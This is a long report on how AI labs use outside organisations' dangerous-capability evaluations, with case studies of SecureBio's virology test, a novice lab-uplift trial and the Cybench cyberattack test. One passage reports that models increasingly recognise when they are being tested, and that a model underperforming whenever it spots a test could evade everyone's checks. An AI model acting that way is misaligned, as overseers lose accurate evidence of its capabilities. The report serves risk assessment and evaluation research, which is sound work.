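# Using other organisations' evaluations of AI models for risk assessment, comparison and forecasting

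## External evaluations and the case for using them

Labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. For example, they check whether a model could break into a computer network, do AI research with little human help, or help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks or questions, with a scoring rule, that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation uses tasks that stand in for steps towards serious harm. Labs publish the scores in a system card, the report on test results and safety findings that accompanies a new model.

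Most of these tests are in-house evaluations, written by the lab that developed the model. An external evaluation comes from another organisation, such as a university group, a nonprofit, a government institute or a rival lab. In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (September 2024), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a lab should run external evaluations even in areas where it has its own tests. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what labs do about safety. His argument is one sentence in a long list of recommendations, but it contains several claims, which do not all have the same justification.

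### How a score reaches a release decision

A lab begins with a threat model, a description of who might use its AI model to do harm and how. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, described in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026). A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It gave the general-release version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as the previous model, and restricted the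 version with looser safeguards to vetted users.

When a threshold is described in words, somebody has to choose the tasks that test for it and decide what result would meet it. Labs often do this in two stages. One developer's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, begins with preliminary tests. If these cannot rule out proficiency in a hazardous area, the company runs in-depth tests of whether the model has met the threshold. The preliminary tests are rule-out tests, meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Failure is reassuring, since a model that cannot answer textbook questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Success is inconclusive, because a model that can answer them may still be unable to give that guidance.

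The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get it to succeed. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing power that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Much of it happens in the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. Testers also want a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for an inability. A carelessly built harness can make a capable model look harmless, and readers can't tell this from the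 score alone.

### Borrowing a test and admitting a tester

People use the phrase "external evaluation" to mean either running a test that someone else wrote or letting someone else test the model, which causes much confusion. As defined above, an external evaluation is a test that someone else wrote, regardless of who runs it. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that runs tests on the lab's model, even if it didn't write them.

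Early biology testing shows that a lab can use outside researchers' tests without giving them access to its model. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how OpenAI used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, to judge biological capabilities, and how Anthropic used GPQA. Outside researchers wrote both tests, but a lab can run tests like these on its own computers.

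SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its own benchmarks on an unreleased OpenAI model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. OpenAI supplied several variants of the model, including one without biological safeguards at any level. Variants with the full production safeguards always refused the requests in SecureBio's test of screening evasion, but an early variant with only the system's biological filters switched off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. OpenAI might have found the same gap by running SecureBio's benchmark itself, but it would then also have chosen the settings, judged the result and decided whether to disclose it.

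Third-party testing is a greater burden on a lab than running another organisation's test itself, and it depends on what access the lab grants. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access by how deeply evaluators can reach into the model, what the lab tells them about it, and how long they have. They note that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access makes evaluators more likely to find a capability the model has, but it also takes a good deal of staff time and carries some risk of leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access remains at the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

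External evaluation is now fairly regular at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most detailed reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR (a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own) tested Anthropic's latest model before release.

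Stein-Perlman recommends that labs both run outside evaluators' tests and give those evaluators access to their models. He writes that labs might run METR's tests of autonomous work, but that "this does not substitute for offering access to METR".

### Three claims and what each assumes

Using another organisation's eval is easy to justify when a lab has none of its own. Stein-Perlman writes that even when a lab does have one, using others' evals "can improve its risk assessment" and can enable observers "to understand the eval better and to predict future models' performance". He does not argue this at length, so the reasoning for each claim has to come partly from the rest of his post and partly from other sources.

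Using tests from other organisations can improve a lab's risk assessment. People who write tests at the same lab share colleagues, a threat model and habits of thought. A test from elsewhere may contain a task that none of them considered, or an answer key without their mistakes. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that outside evaluators can expose blind spots and badly set thresholds because they bring different expertise and methods. This argument assumes that the lab's tests and the outside tests err at least partly independently, so that a dangerous model missed by one has a fair chance of being caught by the other.

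**Outsiders can interpret external evaluations more easily.** A reader often can't tell whether 62% on a lab's in-house test is a high score. If the test comes from outside the lab and its author has published the tasks, the reader can look at them and compare the score with those of human experts and other labs' models. The comparison can also show how good the lab's elicitation is. Stein-Perlman gave an example in a 2025 review of the labs' reports. Anthropic had run part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part, so the two testers' scores for that model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic did say that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but if the test had been in-house, outsiders would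 have had no second score to compare.

The same case shows that this claim assumes equal test conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions a report must state: how the testers accessed the model, its settings, the tools it had, its limit on words or queries, and the hardware where that matters. If these differ, two labs can report scores on the same benchmark that measure different things, as they have with the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, which rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts.

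Forecasting the next model's score on a test requires past scores on the same test. Labs can collect these in-house, and Stein-Perlman advises them to run their tests on smaller, weaker models and plot the scores against compute. Outsiders usually don't have the resulting trend line, but a shared evaluation, one run on models from more than one lab, makes it public. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, keeps such a record in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the test of safeguards against biological misuse covers 54 models.

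Such a forecast assumes that the test's tasks and scoring stay the same and that models still have room to improve their scores. On external tests, that room has often run out. Models reached human level on GPQA within a year of its publication in 2023. LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024. Transformer reported that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about faulty laboratory instructions, compared with roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. That is close to saturation, where the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers can extend a trend beyond a single test by linking, which places scores from different tests on one scale using models or tasks they have in common, but this requires further assumptions.

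Contamination is the other threat to stability. Once a test is public, its questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models, raising their scores without a matching gain in ability. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. This keeps the scores useful for forecasting but makes them harder to understand, because outsiders cannot read the tasks. A lab choosing an external evaluation therefore has to decide which of Stein-Perlman's benefits it wants most. As a compromise, he suggests sharing such tests privately with other labs, governments and evaluators, and publishing a small, roughly random sample.

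### How much a second test is worth

The claim about risk depends mostly on the independence assumption, and an example with invented figures shows how much. Suppose that 20% of models like the one under test are dangerous. The lab's own test clears a model if it finds no dangerous capability and flags it otherwise. It clears 30% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, so the test clears 60 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. A cleared model therefore still has a 60 in 780 chance of being dangerous, or 7.7%.

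Now the lab adds an external test with the same error rates. The table follows the same 1,000 models.

| Results | Dangerous models left | Safe models left | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| First test clears | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Both clear, independent errors | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
| Both clear, errors half shared | 39 | 684 | 5.4% |
| Both clear, identical errors | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
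| First clears, independent second flags | 42 | 72 | 37% |

The two tests are independent if, among dangerous models, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among safe models. Each clear result then cuts the odds of danger to a third of their previous value, from 1:4 to 1:12 and then to 1:36. If the tests make identical errors, the first result already determines the second, and the lab learns nothing from the test it paid for. In the half-shared row, which is midway between these cases, the external test misses 65% of the dangerous models that the lab's test missed and clears 95% of the safe models that it cleared, so more than half of the benefit of the second test is lost.

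The last row is perhaps the best reason to run the second test. A lab that ran only its own test would have put the probability that the model is dangerous at 7.7%, but given both results it is 37%. Most models with this pair of results are still safe (72 of the 114), so the sensible response is to investigate before drawing a conclusion.

The value of an external evaluation thus depends on how much its errors differ from those of the lab's own evaluations, and even a good evaluation can share those errors. One reason to expect a fair amount of shared error is that when a lab runs somebody else's test, its own staff still do the elicitation. A team that gets too little performance out of a model on its own tasks will probably do the same on borrowed ones. Published scores from other testers can reveal the shortfall, as they did with RE-Bench, and a third-party evaluator can avoid it by using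 its own harness and skills.

The model itself can also cause in-house and external tests to make the same errors. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its general-release twin, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test could do so on everybody's tests. Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of in-house and external tests are correlated, so it is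 hard to say which row of the table comes closest to practice.

### What the labs' reports left unexplained

Better evidence helps only if the lab says which results it would count as evidence of danger. In a 2025 review, Stein-Perlman concluded that the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the reports did not explain how the companies got from evaluation scores to that conclusion.

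- OpenAI gave results for its o3 model on four biology tests. On one it remarked that the test was close to saturation, and on the other three the model matched or beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain why it nonetheless believed that o3 fell short of its threshold.
- Google DeepMind supported its finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and offered no human scores for comparison.
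- Anthropic attached thresholds to many of its tests, mostly without saying what they meant or which of them its conclusion depended on.
- On cyberattack, OpenAI argued that its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking exercises. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI named no score that would have changed its mind.

External evaluations would have solved only part of this problem. They provide human baselines and other models' scores, which Google DeepMind's biology results lacked, but no outside author can tell a lab where its own threshold lies. LAB-Bench, which was already an external test, illustrates this. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called its version of the test saturated and said it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic later reported that the Claude 4 models were below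 the threshold on the same test, without mentioning its earlier statement.

The system cards of late 2026 are better on some of these points. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", and does much the same for cyberattack and AI self-improvement, so readers can see which results OpenAI relied on. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) explains its CB-2 finding on the grounds that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had disqualified that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 sets out eight numbered claims about the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions, and lists ways the argument could be wrong.

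At least one important threshold, CB-2, still has no stated trigger score. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's newest card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have crossed the line. Anthropic had teams of experts work on biological problems with Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that the results would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The reader cannot tell whether 20 days, or a 5 for feasibility, would have crossed the threshold.

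Mowshowitz also uses an outside measurement to dispute Anthropic's finding that its models have not sped up its own research enough to cross its threshold for automated AI research. In a report published days before the card, METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside the company, and possibly as much as 3. The comparison is imperfect because METR's estimate concerns a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in capability. Still, readers of Anthropic's account alone would not have known that the finding was open to dispute.

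In the 2025 review, Stein-Perlman himself raised a more basic doubt, writing that he did not expect test results to affect the companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If he is right, the claim about risk assessment matters much less, because a more accurate estimate protects people only if it changes a decision. Outsiders would still benefit, since governments and the public could act on what they learned. The SecureBio episode is some evidence against the doubt, because OpenAI changed its model after an outside finding. But it is only one case, and OpenAI changed the model's refusals, which are easier to change than a launch date.

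### The objection from fit

A lab might answer that its own tests suit its purpose best, because it knows its threat model, its safeguards and the wording of its threshold, and can write tasks to match. An outside author had other aims, perhaps to measure general scientific knowledge or to rank models. This is a fair point, particularly about CB-2. No quiz measures whether a model can stand in for a rare expert, and Anthropic's exercise with expert teams comes much closer to measuring that.

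This objection doesn't apply to Stein-Perlman's proposal, which adds tests without replacing any. The lab keeps its well-fitted test and gives it as much weight as before. The added test can be useful even if it fits poorly. Suppose the external test in the example above misses 60% of dangerous models, twice as many as the lab's own, but still clears 90% of safe ones. If its errors are independent, a clear result on both tests lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 5.3%, from 7.7% with the lab's test alone. That is slightly lower than with the better test whose errors were half shared.

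Adding external tests also produces more false alarms. With two independent tests, 152 of the 800 safe models in the example are flagged at least once, compared with 80 under the lab's test alone, and somebody has to investigate each one. A lab in a hurry will be tempted to blame an unwelcome flag on poor fit, and sometimes it will be right. The remedy is to do what Stein-Perlman recommends for capability thresholds generally, which is to express them as scores on particular tests and decide in advance what the lab will do if a model reaches them. Without such a commitment, a lab can publish a worrying score from an external test and still release the model without breaking any of its own rules.

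## A virology test that several labs report

Within eleven weeks in 2025, three labs reported results on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT): OpenAI for o3 in April, Anthropic for Claude Opus 4 in May and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. SecureBio has since run the test on newer models from several labs, and other researchers have measured whether models from 2025 helped beginners with real laboratory work. VCT is therefore a good case for checking whether a shared test improves risk assessment and helps outsiders interpret the results.

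### What the test contains

VCT has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory, such as isolating viruses, altering their genes and growing tissue. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous AI capabilities. The question writers aimed to test knowledge that competent laboratory workers need but can't easily find on the web. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people usually acquire it through practice. Other experts reviewed the questions. SecureBio chose dual-use methods, which could serve both medical research and weapons development, and left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

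The questions come in several answer formats. In the easiest, the model picks the single correct answer. In the multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends, the model must select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. Someone guessing on a list of five statements has a 1 in 31 chance of choosing exactly the right set, compared with 1 in 5 when only one answer is correct.

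Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, in the multiple-response format. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, quotes this figure from the 2025 paper that introduced VCT. One reason the average looks so low for experts is that an expert who judges four out of five statements correctly scores nothing on that question.

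Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen experts took the test, each answering only part of it. SecureBio therefore gives two results for a model: its overall accuracy and the percentage of experts it outperformed. OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 43.8%, the highest of any model by June 2025. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

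### Sharing the test privately

Publishing a test of this kind could do harm. Each question asks how to solve a realistic laboratory problem, and the writers chose problems whose solutions are hard to look up. A few hundred of these with an answer key would make a useful troubleshooting manual for someone trying to grow a dangerous virus.

Private sharing avoids most of this danger, because a lab can run the test and publish a score without publishing the questions. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, write that SecureBio has licensed evaluations to several labs. They also mention research grants from the "Foundation Model Forum" (apparently the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers), but do not say that it distributed VCT.

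SecureBio's published assessment rules protect the tests further. When SecureBio runs a private test for a lab, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so that developers can't tune a model to particular tasks. It forbids labs from training on its tests. It also keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the other tasks. A model that does much better on the tasks that labs have seen may have been trained on them.

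These rules protect against contamination as well as misuse. Outsiders cannot read the questions, but SecureBio publishes its own reports, and developers may not redact unfavourable findings from them. If SecureBio removes hazardous details, it states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

Mueller and Donoughe also write that model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests. But a developer can cite a test without publishing a score. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological results from xAI, only a draft framework in which the company wrote that it had "examined utilizing" four tests.

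### One test, three ways of reporting it

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares how the three labs presented their results in spring 2025. All three used some version of VCT, but the details differed.

| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | One correct answer | All correct answers | One correct answer |
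| Confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Human expert baseline | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used an early version of VCT with a slightly different set of questions. Google DeepMind called it VMQA, its former name, so readers might not have recognised it as the same test.

The answer format made a large difference to scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. When SecureBio tested both in the multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's easier format may have been saturated, which would have hidden the improvement. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and it could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 report.

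A difference of this size is harder to judge without a confidence interval. On 322 questions, a score of 44% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, if one treats the questions as a random sample of those SecureBio might have written. A 9-point lead is therefore probably real, while a 3-point lead might be due to chance.

When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed experts on three of the six chemistry and biology tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. On VCT, part of Gemini's apparent lead comes from the test format, because the experts answered in the multiple-response format and Gemini in the easier one.

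Outsiders could find and partly repair all of these faults because SecureBio had published an expert baseline and could rerun the models. They couldn't do this for another external evaluation in Anthropic's report, a private set of 33 questions that Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrote about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or reasoning and planning. VCT seems to have been easier to interpret mainly because SecureBio had published its design and several labs had used it, and outside authorship alone would probably have helped little.

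Anthropic's in-house trial of bioweapon planning was even harder to interpret. Ho and Berg point out that people with only the internet scored 25%, and that Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. The threshold would therefore be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

### A checklist for reports

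Reed and colleagues judged the reports against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, had proposed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- why the test is relevant to a threat, with an example question and the results that would rule a capability in or out
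- how the authors built and scored it
- which version of the model the testers used, with what safeguards and elicitation
- the model's results, with a measure of uncertainty
- human results or another point of comparison
- how the lab reached its overall conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a weak test with thorough documentation can score well. When a detail is too hazardous to publish, the lab can show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

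For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report independently, then all three authors met to settle disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were met in full by at least one report, eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or concrete results that would have overturned the lab's conclusion.

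Reporting quality varied considerably between tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's best result was 5 of 19, on VCT and one other test. A lab could therefore use an external evaluation and still report it poorly. The comparison is limited because it covers only three reports from one spring, and Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied a standard they had helped write. Two SecureBio employees had also helped write it. But readers can easily check most of the individual findings, such as a missing baseline.

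### SecureBio's reports and the problem of refusals

SecureBio's own pre-release reports avoid many of these inconsistencies, because one organisation runs the same set of tests on models from different labs. For a week in April 2026 it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system's biological content filter switched off. It compared the model with leading competitors on four sets of questions:

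- VCT
- the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, on essential methods for any molecular biology laboratory
- the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on work with viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse
- World Class Bio, 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It also outperformed every expert who had taken the test, which only Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before.

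Refusals complicate such comparisons because a model gets no points for a question it declines to answer. To correct for this, SecureBio also calculates the score on only the questions the model answered. If a model refuses a fraction r of the questions and answers a fraction c of the others correctly, its uncorrected score is (1 − r) × c and its corrected score is c.

The correction can change which model scores higher. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and had a corrected score of 57.2%. Counting its refusals as wrong answers would lower this to about 48%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused only 4.9%. GPT-5.4 therefore ranks above GPT-5.5 only when the scores are corrected.

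A corrected score represents the whole test only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. This is doubtful, because a model probably refuses the questions that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. If r is the share of questions refused and c is the corrected score, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from (1 − r) × c to (1 − r) × c + r. For GPT-5.4 on World Class Bio, that range is about 48% to 64%. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen test. If a model refuses 90% of a test and has a corrected score of 70%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, so the corrected score is almost useless as an estimate of accuracy on the whole test.

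Even the definition of a refusal can be unclear. On tasks that required biological software, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help and then gave much of the answer as a supposedly safer alternative. SecureBio excluded these attempts from the corrected score, even though the model had earned points on them. This is reasonable for measuring capability without refusals, but some of the excluded answers may have been harmful.

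A better solution is to test a helpful-only model, which SecureBio calls "railfree". SecureBio had access to one for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group in June 2026. One task was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening used by DNA suppliers. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a new record, reliably finding a known but inconvenient method that got past one commercial screening algorithm.

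After the release, SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals. The model answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. OpenAI and outside readers thus learned of a specific weakness that a capability score would not have shown.

### What the VCT scores show over time

The table gives some multiple-response scores on VCT. SecureBio measured all of them except the Opus 4.5 figure, which comes from TakeOverBench.

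| Test-taker | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Human experts, in their own sub-fields | 22.1% |
| o1 | 35% |
| o3 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's Codex harness | about 54% |

These scores provide a small check on the claim about forecasting. OpenAI's score rose by 8.2 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A straight line through those two results would have predicted about 53.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, very close to its actual score. One good prediction over two months is weak evidence, but no one could have made it from the results in OpenAI's o3 report, where o1 and o3 tied.

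Scores from other sources do not always match this series. In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, although SecureBio's highest score in April was 52.0% on the full test with images. The higher figures may come from the text-only part of VCT, for which SecureBio reports separate scores. Adding them to the table without checking would show a jump in ability that may not have happened.

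### Whether VCT changed a release decision

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of biology tests affecting a release. Anthropic launched it with its ASL-3 protections, which are stricter safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic called this a precaution, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out such help because the model performed better on its evaluations.

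That decision drew on about ten biological evaluations, including VCT and the in-house planning trial. Opus 4 had beaten the expert baseline on VCT, so the test could no longer provide reassurance. Anthropic also called VCT saturated, which Ho and Berg think was probably a mistake, since no model had scored above 43.8% at the time. They considered it implausible that errors in the questions would keep models from scoring above 50%, and later models have done so. But Anthropic did not explain how much weight it gave to VCT, and it might have made the same decision without it.

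A comparison with OpenAI suggests that the score alone did little to determine each lab's conclusion. The 43.8% was the score of o3, which OpenAI had a month earlier judged to be below its own threshold. Ho and Berg describe the two companies' thresholds as pretty similar, yet the lab with the higher-scoring model was less worried. Each lab had other evidence, so either could have been right, but the shared test let outsiders see that the two had treated similar results differently.

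VCT remained in use as models improved. The web page *SecureBio*, on the 2026 evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists VCT alongside long virology tasks and a test of evading DNA screening. By then VCT had little value as a rule-out test for leading models, because those models already outperformed most or all of the experts.

### From a high score to a real danger

Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight AI companies and found that a high score is very ambiguous, which is the usual weakness of rule-out tests. They considered VCT much more informative than the two other common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP (a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge), because VCT tests tacit knowledge relevant to making viruses. But answering a question about a failed experiment is different from carrying out the experiment. They found the danger plausible but saw no strong evidence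 for it, and thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards.

People may not get a model's full ability out of it, so a lab that treats a model's score as the score of a person using it could considerably overestimate the danger. Hindustan Times describes a study by Scale AI's research division in which biology novices took VCT with the help of AI models. They averaged 28%, higher than the experts but about half of what the latest models scored on their own.

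Another is that laboratory work requires physical skill. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that instructions were never the hard part, and that biologists learn by failing repeatedly under a mentor. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to transfer a liquid correctly with a pipette. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

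Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

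The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely, and the data were compatible with anything from a roughly fourfold reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

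The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

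The trial is strong evidence that models that beat virologists on VCT did not give beginners a large advantage in 2025. It does not show how much a determined group could have achieved with more time. It may also have made one part of the work unrealistically easy by providing equipment that attackers would have to acquire without attracting attention.

Some of the failures had causes other than poor manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. It studied the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to select the right fragments from a collection. This step required only a computer, so a model should have been able to do most of it. The trial recorded that 56 people requested the correct fragments, but many had requested several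 and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 combined the right fragments with a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded.

On the original count, 12 out of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the practical stage, compared with 12 out of 29 (41%) on the new count. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, because those who chose the wrong fragments might have failed later anyway. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, bad advice seems to explain much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill.

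VCT does not test DNA assembly, because SecureBio deliberately left out general molecular biology methods. A model could therefore outscore virologists on VCT and still give a beginner the wrong fragments. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test is closer to that step, and GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert on it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with poorly written questions. They expect a new trial with these models could find a larger effect.

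## Cyberattack tests run on models from different labs

A cyberattack test can have a model carry out the work instead of only answering questions about it, as in a virology test, because all of the work happens on a computer and a program can check the result. Several labs adopted the same public cyberattack test, which let outsiders compare their models. By April 2026, however, the best models solved every task that Anthropic gave them from that test. Government and private testers have since built harder tests and kept the tasks private.

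### Cybench, a public test

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four recent "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of security specialists race to find a weakness in a deliberately flawed system and recover a secret string, called the flag. The model works alone in a Linux environment, where it runs commands, reads the output and submits an answer. It gets one point for the right flag and nothing otherwise. The researchers also wrote a solution script for every task to make sure it could be solved.

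Cybench measured the difficulty of its 40 tasks by how long the first human team had taken to solve each one in competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of them. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

OpenAI and UK AISI were already using capture-the-flag tasks, but nobody else could readily run them. Zhang and colleagues published the code and data for their test even though attackers might also benefit. They argued that similar tools were already public and that governments needed evidence about what models could do. According to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), AI companies widely adopted the test.

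The table shows how scores rose. The last four scores come from the chart in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, a web summary of the card's cyber chapter, transcribes that chart.

| Model | Cybench score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| o3-mini | 25% | Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 4 | 38% | TakeOverBench |
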